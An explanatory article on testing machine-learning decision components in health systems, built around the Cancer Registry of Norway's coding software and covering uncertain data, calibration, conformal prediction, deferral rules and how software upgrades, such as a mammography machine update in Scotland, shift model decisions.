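# Testing machine-learning decision components in health systems when data are uncertain and the software keeps changing

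## The problem as a cancer registry met it

The Cancer Registry of Norway is a public body that has collected reports of cancer from the whole country since 1952. Hospitals and laboratories send in the reports, staff and software turn them into standard codes, and researchers, hospitals and policymakers use the resulting statistics. The registry has also begun to try machine learning for this work, using software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Many other health organisations use such models to sort mammograms, estimate which hospital patients are getting worse or assign codes to free text. Each model sits inside a larger system that supplies its data and acts on its output. An *ML-based decision component* is a part of such a system whose output (a score, a class or a code) comes from a model learned from data and affects a decision.

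These components are hard to test because the patient data they rely on are often missing, late or wrong, and both the model and the software around it keep changing. In 2023 a group of software-testing researchers and registry staff described these difficulties in a short paper about the Norwegian system, and said that testing the model on its own would not be enough.

### From a hospital message to a published figure

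When a prostate biopsy in Norway shows cancer, the laboratory sends a copy of the pathology report to the cancer registry. The clinician must file a separate notification through the registry's reporting portal, and the patient cannot opt out. The registry receives more than 300,000 pathology reports a year and received some 86,000 clinical notifications in 2021, according to *Fra hullkort og strikkepinner til maskinlæring*, a history of its data processing (Larønningen and Nygård, 2022). It also receives data from radiotherapy machines, hospital medication systems, the national patient registry and death certificates, and uses the national identity number to link each person's records. *Cancer in Norway 2025*, the registry's annual report (Larsen, Aagnes and colleagues, 2026), states that a cancer case is based on five notifications on average.

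Each report enters the system as a *cancer message* and waits in a queue until a medical coder opens it. The registry had 25 to 30 coders in 2022, and its 2026 annual report names 30 coding staff. Coders read descriptive text and replace it with codes from standard classifications, such as the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. The text mixes Norwegian, English, Swedish, Danish, Greek and Latin, and one report gave the edges of a removed melanoma as starboard, port, front, aft and keel.

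The registry's software for this process is the Cancer Registration Support System, or CaReSS. One part of it, a rule engine with the name GURI, checks the coded message and combines it with others into a *cancer case*, a timeline of one patient's diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. Medical experts write the rules. Laaber, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice*, give this one as an example:

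messageType = H ⟹ (surgery = 96 ⟹ basis > 32)

Under this rule, every type H message with surgery code 96 must have a basis code greater than 32. Surgery and basis are two of the 51 medical variables in a message, and basis records how doctors established the diagnosis. A type H message with surgery code 96 gets the result Pass if its basis code is 60 and Fail if it is 22. A message of any other type gets Not Applied. Another result, Warning, is for values that are possible but doubtful, such as a patient age of 120.

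Aggregation rules then build the case. One of them uses the basis code to decide whether the cancer is morphologically verified, meaning that an examination of cells or tissue confirmed it. Basis 60 gives Yes and basis 46 gives No. Suppose a person or a model enters 46 where 60 was correct. Both numbers exceed 32, so either one passes the validation rule above. Unless another rule or a person catches the error, the case goes into the database as unverified.

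From there it goes into the national statistics. The registry extracted the data for its 2025 figures on 14 April 2026 and published the figures in May, reporting 40,364 new cases for the year. For 2021 to 2025, 92.6% of cases were morphologically verified, a share the registry treats as one indicator of its accuracy.

The natural place for machine learning in this chain is the coder's reading of free text. How far the registry has gone is less clear. Laaber, Yue and colleagues (2023) write in the abstract of *Challenges of Testing an Evolving Cancer Registration Support System in Practice* that learned models "have been introduced" to support human decisions, but in the introduction they write that CaReSS "experiments with" them. They do not name a decision that a model makes. Larønningen and Nygård report that the registry had run several trials of language processing and machine learning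 to see whether software could do the coder's reading, and that these worked tolerably for one cancer type or one kind of sample. They report that scaling up was difficult because pathology reports differ so much in form and language. *Efficient Encoding of Pathology Reports Using Natural Language Processing* (Weegar, Nygård and Dalianis, 2017) describes an earlier system for prostate biopsies that used hand-written rules and no learning. The system reached an average F-score of 0.91 on four fields (the F-score combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of true values found, and 1 is perfect).

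Registries elsewhere have gone further. The main cancer surveillance programme in the United States uses machine learning to extract tumour site and type from pathology reports. *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a pilot the programme produced a first data submission about two months after the end of the diagnosis year, instead of the usual 22. It also warns that model updates can change outputs without clear notice. *Automated data collection in cancer care* (Roman, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey in which 15 of the 23 British and European registries that answered used some automated coding, and 12 of those 15 kept people involved to protect quality. The researchers wrote to 117 registries, and the ones that automate were perhaps more likely to reply.

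### What the testers argued

Laaber and colleagues begin their 2023 argument with uncertain data. A patient's history may contain unknown or incorrect entries, it is uncertain when the evidence is enough to settle a cancer case, and nobody can be sure how the rules will behave when a new type of data arrives. *Data uncertainty* here means doubt about whether an input record is complete, correct, current and of a known kind.

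The registry's software also keeps changing. New treatments and diagnostic methods lead to new rules, regulations shift, programmers fix bugs, and the registry retrains its models when new data come in. This is called *software evolution*, meaning successive changes to code, rules, data pipelines, equipment software or models in a system already in use. In December 2017 the rule engine held 30 validation rules and 32 aggregation rules, and by January 2022 it held 70 and 43. Laaber and colleagues (2024) count 28 dates on which the rules changed, while the engine's source code hardly changed. Medical staff can edit rules through a graphical interface, so a tester who watched only the program code would have missed nearly all of these changes. *Cost Reduction on Testing Evolving Cancer Registry System* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that each new rule moves from a development environment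 to a test environment and then to production. The registry wants tests in all three environments.

Machine learning adds unpredictability. A reader can work out from the H rule what GURI will do with any message, but a learned model has no comparable text. Researchers had already developed ways to test neural networks and to generate inputs for which a model's predictions are uncertain. Laaber and colleagues object that these methods test models only in isolation, which they call "insufficient for our context". They planned to find inputs with high uncertainty and run them both on the model alone and through the whole system.

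The paper sets out challenges and plans, and it reports no experiment on this last claim. The team's first experiments did not settle it either, because they tested the rule engine, which contains no learned model. The project behind the work ended in December 2024, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AI-Powered Testing Infrastructure for Cancer Registry System* page. The 2023 paper offers a plausible argument from people who know one system well. The code a model suggests passes through interfaces and rules that a test on stored data never touches, and the slip from 60 to 46 is an error whose effect depends on what happens downstream. But the rest of the system can also help, because a rule engine rejects impossible combinations and a coder may correct a bad suggestion, so a test of the model alone could make the system look worse than it is. The disagreement is about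 how often the rest of the system creates failures that a model test cannot reveal, and whether finding them is worth the effort.

Testing takes considerable effort at the registry. Coders are part of the system, and Laaber and colleagues see no easy way to simulate these trained specialists in an automated test. They also write that the law forbids using real patient data for testing. Synthetic records are an alternative, but an outsider might still be able to trace them back to real people. At the time of the paper, coders did most of the testing by hand.

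### Why a registry matters for safety

A registry treats no patients, but its data affect them indirectly. *Kreftregisteret* (Ursin, 2022), the director's account of the registry's previous ten years, describes the publication in 2014 of results for individual hospitals from eight clinical registries. Hospitals turned out to differ, for example, in how they defined a clear margin after prostate surgery, and an intense debate followed. The registry also runs and monitors the national screening programmes, so its codes help to show whether screening works. Other models are tested against its records. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health describes a breast-screening database of more than four million examinations, with diagnoses attached, as a good basis for testing machine-learning systems. If a cancer in that database were miscoded, a model that had classified it correctly would be marked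 wrong.

Errors in a cancer registry carry a different risk from errors in a clinical tool. A screening program that misses a tumour harms one woman, whose cancer may surface a year or two later. A bedside alarm can fail within minutes, and if it sounds too often, nurses stop responding to it. A wrong registry code changes nobody's treatment that day. The harm comes later, when the codes are combined into averages, so systematic errors are much more serious than scattered ones. If 1% of a year's 40,364 cases had a wrong code, about 400 cases would be affected. Spread at random over the country, they would barely change most national figures. If they all came from one laboratory that had changed its report template, they would look like a real difference between hospitals.

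Registry errors are also easier to repair, provided someone notices them. The registry routinely revises past years, and its count for 2024 rose from 38,811 to 39,338 between April 2025 and April 2026 as more information came in. But errors are hard to notice because no patient is there to contradict the number. The latest annual report shows how a change in processing can look like a change in medicine. The registry altered how it derives the stage of breast cancers and relaxed its rules on missing components. As Larsen and colleagues explain, the share of stage II cases rose compared with earlier editions, the share of unknown stage fell, and survival fell in stages I and II and in the unknown group, although no woman's outcome had changed. The registry knew about this change and announced it, but a retrained model that shifted the stages in the same way would have produced the same tables.

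### The vocabulary of tests and accuracy

A *unit test* checks one small piece of software by itself. For the H rule, a tester would enter surgery 96 with basis 32 and expect Fail, then basis 33 and expect Pass. An *integration test* checks that two pieces work together. For example, the aggregation rule for morphological verification compares basis codes as text, and one of those codes is 00. If another component passed that code on as a number, 00 would become 0, match nothing in the rule's lists and leave the field empty, even though both pieces had passed their unit tests. A *system test* sends a whole message through the real interface and checks the cancer case that comes out.

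The same distinction applies to models. *Model-level testing* means testing the model alone on a stored dataset, roughly like a unit test. *System-level testing* means testing the assembled system, including the model, through its real interfaces.

Every test needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether an output is right. For surgery 96 and basis 32, the oracle is the written rule. For a model that reads pathology reports, it is usually a human coder's answer, and coders make mistakes. If the model and the coder disagree on 40 of 1,000 reports, the tester does not yet know how many of the 40 are the model's errors.

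Most medical models produce a score, and the *decision threshold* is the score above which the system acts, for example by flagging a mammogram. Imagine 1,000 women at screening, 10 of whom have cancer, and a clinic that calls back everyone the model flags. *Sensitivity* is the share of the 10 cancers that the model flags. *Specificity* is the share of the 990 healthy women whom it leaves alone. The *recall rate* is the share of all 1,000 who come back for further tests. (In machine-learning papers "recall" usually means sensitivity, a different quantity.) With invented numbers, a lower threshold has this effect:

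| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 80% | 94.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 90% | 90.0% | 10.8% |

Finding one more cancer means 49 more false alarms. The model cannot determine whether that is a good trade, which is a medical and political question.

Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, such as the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, two women with cancer score 0.9 and 0.6, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores from the women without cancer and the 0.6 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is five out of six pairs, or about 0.83. If a software change halved every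 score, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.5 the system would no longer flag anyone.

*Retrospective validation* tests a model on past records whose answers are already on file. *Prospective validation* fixes the model and the threshold, then tests them on new cases as they arrive. A coding model might agree with the coders on 9,600 of 10,000 stored reports (96%) but on only 900 of the next 1,000 (90%), because a laboratory had introduced a template that none of the stored reports used.

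## Uncertain data and uncertain predictions

When a coding model's agreement with human coders drops from 96% to 90%, the cause may be the reports or the model. *Data uncertainty* is doubt about the record itself, whether or not a model uses it. *Predictive uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model's output for a given input is right. The two often occur together, since a blurred scan or a half-empty form is hard to classify. But a wrong record can also lead to a prediction with almost no predictive uncertainty, and the usual measures cannot detect this case.

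### Missing, wrong, late and new data

The invented examples below turn each kind of data uncertainty into a test.

| Kind | Example | Test input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | An intensive-care record has no lactate value | The same record with and without the value | The documented fallback runs |
| Erroneous | A clerk types C67 (bladder) instead of C61 (prostate) | A correct message with one valid code swapped for another | A comparison with the patient's other messages raises a warning |
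| Late or backdated | A biopsy report from March arrives in June | The same messages in several orders of arrival | The same final cancer case every time |
| New type | A laboratory starts sending results of a new genetic test | A message type that no rule or training record contains | The message goes to a coder |

Deleting values at random is a weak test of how a model handles missing data. A laboratory may lose a blood sample by accident, a hospital may measure lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply) less often in older patients, or a doctor may skip the test because the patient looks well. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend stress tests across all such patterns. When doctors skip the test for healthy-looking patients, a missing result suggests that the patient is well, and a model can learn to rely on that. If the hospital then starts measuring lactate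 in everybody, the model loses this information even though the patients are the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats this as a separate type of change, in which only what staff record, and when, differs. Bakumenko and colleagues also want developers to specify in advance how a model should work when inputs are missing, which gives testers a written rule to check against. For example, a model that reads clinical notes and vital signs should have a set way of working from vital signs alone.

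Errors can also be systematic. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, give the example of a hospital that adopts an ultrasound device whose measurements are higher on average. Software that still uses thresholds set for the old device then reports too many hearts as abnormal. A tester can simulate this by adding a constant to every measurement in a stored dataset and counting the extra abnormal results.

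Late data can distort a test. A stored record usually includes results that arrived after the day of the decision. To find out how a model would perform on the third day of a hospital stay, a tester needs to know when each value was measured and when it reached the system, and must exclude anything that arrived after the third day.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Researchers classify predictive uncertainty by its cause. *Aleatoric* uncertainty arises when the input itself allows more than one answer, so even a perfect reader could not be certain. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model, often because its training data held too few similar cases. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input x as truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P is the real distribution of answers, not a model's estimate of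 it.

A medical example is a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image is too unclear for anyone to decide, the best output is a probability, which the patient can use to choose further tests. If the image shows an implant and the training set had few images of implants, an expert should label it, and the developers can add it to the training data. If the file is not an ultrasound image, the program should reject it and raise an alert.

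The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear in practice. When a laboratory value is missing, for example, the uncertainty is aleatoric under Weiss and colleagues' approach, which treats missing information as a random influence. Zhang and colleagues class missing data as epistemological because better data would reduce the uncertainty. The two approaches differ in whether they treat the record as fixed. More training cannot recover the value from the existing record, but a nurse can draw more blood to measure it. There may also be an epistemic part if the training hospital always measured lactate and the model was never trained on a record without it. For testing, identifying what would remove the uncertainty is more useful than deciding how to label it.

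More examples of a rare tumour would reduce a model's epistemic uncertainty, but some uncertainty would remain. The slide may be ambiguous even to a pathologist, and some of the model's uncertainty comes from choices that more data do not settle. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes 59,400 models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, all applied to the same 100 patients. Larger training samples reduced the variation that came from estimation, but the variation from modelling choices, measurement procedures and differences between populations remained large, even among models that performed well on average. A hospital that has only one model cannot see how much other models' estimates for the same patient would differ.

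The mistyped code fits neither category. Suppose a clerk enters C67, the code for bladder cancer, for a man with prostate cancer. A model that works from coded fields then receives a complete and typical record of bladder cancer, and it returns the bladder category with a probability of 0.99. The output matches the record but is wrong for the patient. No calculation on the model's output can reveal the error, because the same output would be correct for a real bladder cancer. A second source can reveal it, such as the other notifications that a registry holds for the same patient.

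### Calibration and disagreement

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens: of all reports to which it gives a confidence of 80%, about 80% should have the right code. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, compute it by sorting n predictions into M bins B₁ to B_M by confidence:

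ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − mean confidence(B_m)|

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. For 800 of them, the average confidence is 0.95 and 720 (90%) are right. For the other 200, the average confidence is 0.60 and 120 (60%) are right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04. A low calibration error does not make a model useful. If 1% of women at screening have cancer, a model that gives every woman a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish women who have cancer from those who don't.

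Disagreement gives a different kind of evidence. Developers train several models on the same task from different random starting points, an *ensemble*, and compare the outputs. The spread of a probability distribution p is its *entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, which is largest when all answers are equally likely. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, split the entropy of the average prediction p̄ of N models into two parts:

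H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(p_n) + disagreement

The average entropy of the single models stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, their *mutual information*, for epistemic uncertainty. With four models, two possible answers and logarithms to base 2, invented cases come out like this:

| Case | Probability of cancer from the four models | Total | Average of single models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
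| Ambiguous slide | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar tumour | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mistyped code | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both the slide and the tumour, so only the disagreement between the networks distinguishes them. The mistyped code appears to be the safest case. *Monte Carlo dropout* is a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation. It repeats the prediction with one network, switching off random parts of it each time.

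The best method for estimating uncertainty depends on the task. Jebeli and colleagues compared six methods on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina and found that none was best overall. Averaging the predictions for 20 altered copies of each image cut one model's calibration error for glaucoma from 0.171 to 0.059 but raised it for diabetic eye disease from 0.045 to 0.063. Methods that needed more computation did not reliably beat the model's plain confidence score. The models in their ensembles shared one fixed image-reading network and differed only in a small final layer, which probably limited how much their predictions could differ. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, found that ensembles were clearly the best calibrated on skin images. But the five methods they tested ranked the difficulty of images similarly, with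 correlations between 0.54 and 0.91, so changing the method may not reveal many new problem cases.

### A guarantee and the assumption behind it

*Split conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training. Each case gets a *nonconformity score*, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a bad prediction has a high score. If α is the tolerated share of misses, the threshold q is the r-th smallest score, where

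r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. (If r is larger than n, q is infinite.) For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is at most q. The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.

For example, with nine calibration reports and α = 0.2, r = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The scores in order are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.20, 0.28, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, so q is the eighth score, 0.60, and an answer needs a probability of at least 0.40 to enter the set. A report with probabilities of 0.90 for invasive cancer, 0.08 for an early non-invasive tumour and 0.02 for benign tissue gets the set {invasive}. With probabilities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, the set is {invasive, non-invasive}. With 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the set is empty, and the system needs a policy for handling empty sets.

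The guarantee comes from ranking the new report's score with the nine old ones, from lowest to highest. If nothing distinguishes the new report from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It is at most q when it takes one of the first eight, which happens 80% of the time. This holds however good or bad the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. It does require the data to be *exchangeable*, which *WATCH* (2025) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the cases.

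A software change can break this assumption without changing the model. Suppose an interface update cuts off the last line of each report, where the pathologist often puts the conclusion. The model file and q = 0.60 stay the same, but right answers now tend to get lower probabilities. If only six in ten new scores are 0.60 or less, the sets contain the right answer 60% of the time instead of 80%, with no warning in the output. Retraining the model also makes the old threshold invalid, because that threshold came from the old model's scores.

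Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on tissue images, using networks trained on images from three clinics. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, met its target on further images of the same kind but fell short on images from two other clinics. It also fell short when they changed the proportion of tumour images in the original data. Recalculating the threshold with 1,000 images from the new clinics returned coverage to its target, but experts have to label new cases after each such change.

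Coverage is an average, so it can be valid overall but poor for the patients who matter most. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of death in intensive care on 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, calibrating separately for patients with and without a chosen measurement. With one model, overall coverage was 89.5% against a target of 90%, but the prediction set included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would have covered more than 89%. Calibrating by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage of the deaths to 90.8%, but the prediction sets for 63.7% of patients then included both death and survival, which gave doctors no indication of which to expect.

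### Using uncertain inputs as tests

Laaber and colleagues planned to test the registry's models with highly uncertain inputs, building partly on *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Validator in Deep Learning Models for Cyber-Physical System Data* (Catak, Yue and Ali, 2022). Catak, Yue and Ali measured uncertainty with dropout and trained a second classifier to predict from it which labels were wrong. On four datasets from software-controlled machines, higher uncertainty went with worse performance. If that held for registry data, testers with limited time would find more failures per case by starting with the most uncertain cases.

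Inputs with uncertain predictions are also useful for exposing unstable behaviour. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports on models that answer multiple-choice questions about clinical images. Adding "none of the above" to the options made some correct answers change to wrong ones, although the right option was still available. Before the change, the models had been more uncertain about those answers than about the ones that stayed correct.

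A high uncertainty score does not explain why a model failed, however. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images with the highest entropy from a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits and judged only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. The rest included invalid images and clear digits that the model could not classify. A wrong answer on a clear digit is a fault that more training may fix. If a digit could be a 3 or an 8, a "wrong" answer is weak evidence of a fault, and more training data will not help. Laaber and colleagues hoped that additional training data would resolve some of the problems they found, so they would first need to separate the ambiguous cases from the faults.

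Weiss and colleagues built a generator that makes deliberately ambiguous inputs by blending two classes into one image. They compared 16 *supervisors*, programs that flag inputs on which a network is likely to fail. The entropy of the network's output separated ambiguous digits from normal ones with an AUC of 0.97, but reached only 0.78 for corrupted digits. Another supervisor measured how far the network's internal activity was from anything seen in training. Its AUC was 0.98 for pictures of clothing fed to the digit model, but 0.31, worse than chance, for ambiguous digits. These small grey images are far simpler than a pathology slide, but in health systems too, a test set chosen with one score will lack the failures that the score does not detect.

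A test set made up of the most uncertain records leaves out confident errors, which can be numerous. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), the 30% most uncertain records from an outside group of patients contained about 61% of the errors. That is about twice what random selection would find, but about 39% of the errors were still among the records that looked safer. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector whose worst errors remained after both dropout and *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one constant. These errors combined high confidence with little disagreement.

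High-uncertainty inputs are therefore useful for finding faults, but testing only them overstates the failure rate on ordinary cases and misses confident mistakes. A tester also needs a random sample of confident predictions, extra cases from rare classes, and records with deliberate errors, such as the swap from C61 to C67.

### Uncertainty scores in a new setting

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it now receives. An uncertainty score would be most useful during such a shift, if it rose whenever the model received data it could not handle. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested this with 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid lumps, 3,574 of them malignant. In each of five rounds, they held back 1,000 images and used the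 rest to train five networks, calibrate them and choose thresholds. An image went to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much or if the predicted probability of cancer was in the middle range. Other images got an automatic suggestion for or against a needle biopsy. They then applied the same models and thresholds, unchanged, to 614 images from another dataset.

| Measure | Original dataset | Outside dataset |
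|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 83.7% |

The jump in referrals is partly reassuring, because the procedure withheld its suggestion for most of the unfamiliar images. But the biopsy thresholds depend on the probabilities, which had become unreliable. The experiment does not show why, because the outside dataset differed from the original in more than one way. It had a much smaller share of malignant images (38% against 71%), and the researchers cropped its lumps with detailed outlines instead of the rectangular boxes used in the original data. Some of the decline in reliability may therefore come from image processing rather than from differences between patients.

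In other studies, coverage on new groups of patients ranged from on target to far below it. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that predict death from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on groups of patients left out of training. A simple model of grouped gene activity averaged 0.910 coverage against a target of 0.90, while models that used single genes fell well short, although they ranked patients competitively. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports five kidney-disease models with a perfect AUC of 1.00 on their own test data. On a small demonstration dataset from elsewhere, their AUC was no better than chance and conformal coverage fell to between 0.21 and 0.25. This was a deliberate stress test on very different patients,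 so it doesn't show how far coverage usually falls.

Ranking cases by uncertainty can also fail. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that as shifts grew stronger, withholding the most uncertain predictions became less effective at removing errors, and the remaining predictions were often wrong despite low uncertainty scores. Good results on the developer's test set are therefore weak evidence that the scores will work at a particular hospital. The hospital has to test them again on its own data when it installs a model or changes the software that feeds it.

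### Handing cases to a person

A *deferral rule* determines which cases a person must see. Under the simplest rule, the system acts on the model's output if the uncertainty score is at most a threshold τ and otherwise sends the case to an expert. To test the rule, researchers vary τ and plot the error rate among the cases not deferred against coverage, the share of cases not deferred.

Suppose there are 40 errors among 1,000 reports, and the 100 most uncertain reports are deferred. If those include 25 of the errors, 15 remain among 900, and the error rate falls from 4% to 1.7%. Deferring 100 reports at random would leave it at 4%. If the 100 most uncertain reports contained only one error, 39 would remain and the rate would rise to 4.3%. Jebeli and colleagues report the error rate at 90% coverage, as in this example, and the largest coverage at which the error rate stays within 5%.

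Deferring uncertain cases to an expert can lower a model's performance on the cases it keeps. Lechuga López and colleagues tested models that detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. Their main model had an AUC of 0.739 on all cases, but 0.705 on the cases it kept, averaged over different amounts of deferral. Correct predictions often had high uncertainty and wrong ones low uncertainty, especially for less common conditions. The likely reason is that most patients without a rare condition get a predicted probability near zero. A patient who has the condition and gets 0.4 looks uncertain and goes to an expert, while one who gets 0.02 stays with the model and is missed with high confidence. The AUC on kept cases somewhat understates the benefit of deferral, because it ignores what the expert gets right on the deferred cases.

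This problem was not visible in the average calibration error. Temperature scaling slightly improved that error but left the AUC on kept cases at 0.705, as expected, because it rescales scores without changing their order. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the AUC to 0.764 but more than doubled the average calibration error. The deferral rule itself therefore has to be tested on each condition separately.

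It is unsafe to accept every prediction whose conformal set contains a single answer because, as Mehrtens and colleagues point out, the coverage guarantee does not apply to those cases separately. With two possible answers and 90% coverage, the sets could contain both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%, so every accepted prediction would be wrong. It is also unsafe to assume that a good detector of unfamiliar images will pick the right cases to defer. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, uncertainty scores from models trained to recognise the scanner were better for detecting unfamiliar images but worse for deciding when to withhold a classification of the body plane in view.

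The results also depend on the people who review deferred cases. On the original thyroid data, Sadib and colleagues found that 14 of the 3,574 malignant images got a suggestion against biopsy, a miss rate of 0.39%. Another 708 went to review, but no radiologist took part in the experiment. If radiologists missed 5% of those, that would add about 35 missed cancers, more than twice the 14 missed automatically. The deferral rate also affects reviewers' workload. In a registry with 300,000 pathology reports a year, a deferral rate of 31% would leave about 93,000 for the coders, and a rate of 84% would leave about 251,000.

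The deferral rule is also software, and some of its failures have nothing to do with statistics. A system test should include one case just below τ, one just above it and one for which the uncertainty calculation fails, then check where each ends up. In many programming languages, a failed calculation produces a "not a number" value, and checking whether that value is greater than τ returns false. A program that defers a case only when its score is greater than τ would then accept the model's answer even though it had no uncertainty score for that case.

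## How changes elsewhere in the software reach a model's output

A hospital can test a model and its deferral rule thoroughly and still get different decisions after someone updates another program. The model's score depends on its training, its input and the software that runs it. The decision also depends on the threshold and the program that reads the score. A software change can affect any of these. The table traces six kinds of change through an invented hospital system that scores patients for sepsis risk and sounds an alarm when the score is 0.5 or above.

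| What changes | Example | Route to a changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and code lists | The laboratory gives its lactate test a new code | The system finds no lactate under the old code and fills in a typical value, so a sick patient's score falls below 0.5 |
| Data pipeline | A nightly transfer of results moves from 4:00 to 6:00 | The score at 5:00 uses the previous day's results |
| Equipment software | Blood-pressure monitors start to average over a longer period | Short drops in pressure disappear from the data and the score stays low |
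| Runtime libraries | A new version of a mathematical library rounds differently | A score of 0.5000001 becomes 0.4999999 and no alarm sounds |
| The model | The supplier retrains it | The same record gets a different score |
| The threshold | A committee raises it to 0.6 | A patient with a score of 0.55 no longer sets off the alarm |

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that suppliers of commercial mammography models update them regularly. But the other five changes can alter a decision even when the model file stays the same.

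### Changes in patients and care

Patients and medical practice also change, but without a software release or a changelog entry. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for keeping radiology AI safe after release, distinguishes changes in the input data, such as those from new scanners, from changes in how a disease appears or in diagnostic standards. *Infrastructure shift* is a distribution shift caused by a change in how data are extracted and processed, while the patients and their care stay the same.

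A change in the software and a change in clinical practice can produce the same jump on a chart. In April 2023, staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, suddenly began to dismiss one alert much more often. The alert warns them that a patient's isolation precautions do not match the infection. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, report that a technical team found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the live system. But the organisation had ended its universal mask requirement at around that time. The researchers attribute the surge to this change and to problems in the alert's design and in staff culture.

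A tester can check a software change by running the same record through the old and new versions, so any consistent difference in the result comes from the software. A hospital can't test a change in patients or care this way and can only watch for it once it has begun.

### An upgrade to the X-ray machines

In breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland, a software change affected the output of a model that had not itself been changed. Researchers in Aberdeen, working with the supplier, ran a commercial program called Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening examinations carried out between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. At the supplier's threshold, a score of 0.1117 or more meant the woman should come back for further tests. The mammograms were taken on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, a type of X-ray machine on which nobody had previously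 evaluated Mia.

The supplier's threshold did not suit the new site. Among the 45,444 examinations not used in the later calibration, Mia would have recalled 21,929 women (48.3%), while the screening service had recalled about 5%. The supplier then used a calibration set of 16,204 examinations to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for the site.

With the new threshold, Mia's recall rate still jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each machine, although nobody had updated Mia. The researchers checked the image file headers, which record the machine's settings, and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia would have recalled 8.3% to 13.2% of women each month when the machines ran the old version and 23.8% to 38.6% when they ran the new one.

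A change in the women screened is unlikely to explain the jump, since it would probably have affected all the machines at once rather than on staggered dates. The radiologists who read the images first also showed no similar jump. Their monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

The supplier therefore calculated a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. A score of 0.35 would lead to a recall on the old version but not on the new one. The results for the 45,444 examinations were:

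| Decision by | Cancers flagged | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplier's threshold | 298 of 303 (98.3%) | 48.3% |
| Mia, a threshold for each software version | 277 of 303 (91.4%) | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 261 of 303 (86.1%) | 5.4% |

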